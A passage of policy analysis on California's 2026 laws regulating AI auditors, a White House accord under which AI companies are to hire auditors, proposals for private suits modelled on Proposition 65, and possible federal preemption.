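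AB 1405 regulates auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes audits of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

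These rules address problems that have already come up. A member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic while taking part in METR's work there. A registered auditor may not do this during an audit, though METR's work might not have counted as an audit under the law, since it mainly measured the pace of research. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on the website of SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, raises a different problem, METR's reliance on free credits and a model from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Under SB 813, the state would have to consider whether such reliance made an auditor too dependent on the company.

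Both laws became weaker before they passed. An early version of AB 1405 would have kept auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that early versions of that bill would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. That presumption would have given developers a reason to look for a lenient certifier, so dropping it was probably an improvement. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but doesn't have to accept it as proof.

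The benefit for watchdogs is limited because the auditor gives its report to the company, and a designated organization's annual report to the state describes its methods and funding but not its findings on each developer. A watchdog such as the Midas Project could learn how an auditor works without learning whether OpenAI had assessed loss-of-control risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws (MLex, 2026), as did the Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organization. BSA, a software industry group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. This objection would be stronger against compulsory audits. The two laws give the state more than a year to choose its criteria and require it to align them with existing standards where practicable.

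Outside frontier AI, California's SB 1119 makes operators of companion chatbots submit to independent child-safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). In July, Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed that law too. If the Illinois audits prove useful, California could require developers to send it copies, which would take them little extra effort.

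### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

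The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

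Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, or leave the most dangerous risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the criticism is sound. California's criteria could fill this gap, though they may not exist until a year after the companies have hired their auditors.

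Under SB 53, if OpenAI promised in its framework that an independent auditor would examine its test environments every year, skipping the audit would break California law. But OpenAI could leave the promise out, or remove it later and publish its reasons.

### Letting others sue

An auditor can find a breach but can't penalize it. The most direct remedy for a watchdog that lacks legal standing would be a right to sue under SB 53, like the one Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for public interest groups in general.

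California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, already works this way. It requires businesses to warn people about certain toxic chemicals. Private enforcers can sue a business that doesn't, but they must first give the business and public prosecutors 60 days' notice. They can go ahead only if no prosecutor takes up the case, and they keep a quarter of any civil penalty.

A similar rule for SB 53 would force the Attorney General to decide whether to act on a complaint. Suppose the Midas Project had given notice on September 14, when its allegation about OpenAI's missing risk tiers became public. If no prosecutor had sued by mid-November, the group could have asked a court to rule on the allegation.

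Businesses have long complained that lawyers look for missing Proposition 65 warnings and demand settlements, even when the danger is small. A missing risk tier could invite similar suits. The Legislature could limit the right to sue to serious breaches, or let private groups seek court orders but not money.

Legislators have shown little interest in creating a private right to sue for frontier AI. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 1119 was the only AI or privacy bill from California's 2026 session to create a new one, which covers children harmed by companion chatbots, as well as the children's parents. The other bills left enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General.

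### Displacement by federal law

Congress could make much of this work irrelevant. In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. MLex reported that the bill would require transparency and third-party audits from frontier developers nationwide. It would also override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on frontier AI transparency, audits or incident reporting. It had not advanced by September 10.

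A federal law has advantages over state laws. Companies would follow one set of rules, and Arnold and Llerena observe that states often lack the expertise and resources to deal with threats to national security. The FRONTIER Act would also require audits, which California's new laws don't. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company, like many businesses, would prefer federal rules for consistency, but that California could help establish the rules until Congress acts. Newsom also wants national standards.

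Congress could replace state duties with weaker ones, or give enforcement to an agency that doesn't use its powers. If courts read "new" to mean obligations created after the federal law, SB 53 might survive while any amendment to widen its definition of an incident would not. California would then have to keep a definition that arguably didn't cover the Hugging Face attack.

The state's suit against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which might be safer from preemption. They apply to every industry and impose no special duties on frontier developers, so a court could find that the FRONTIER Act left them in force. But the Attorney General would have fewer clear violations to cite if developers no longer had to publish their frameworks and follow them.
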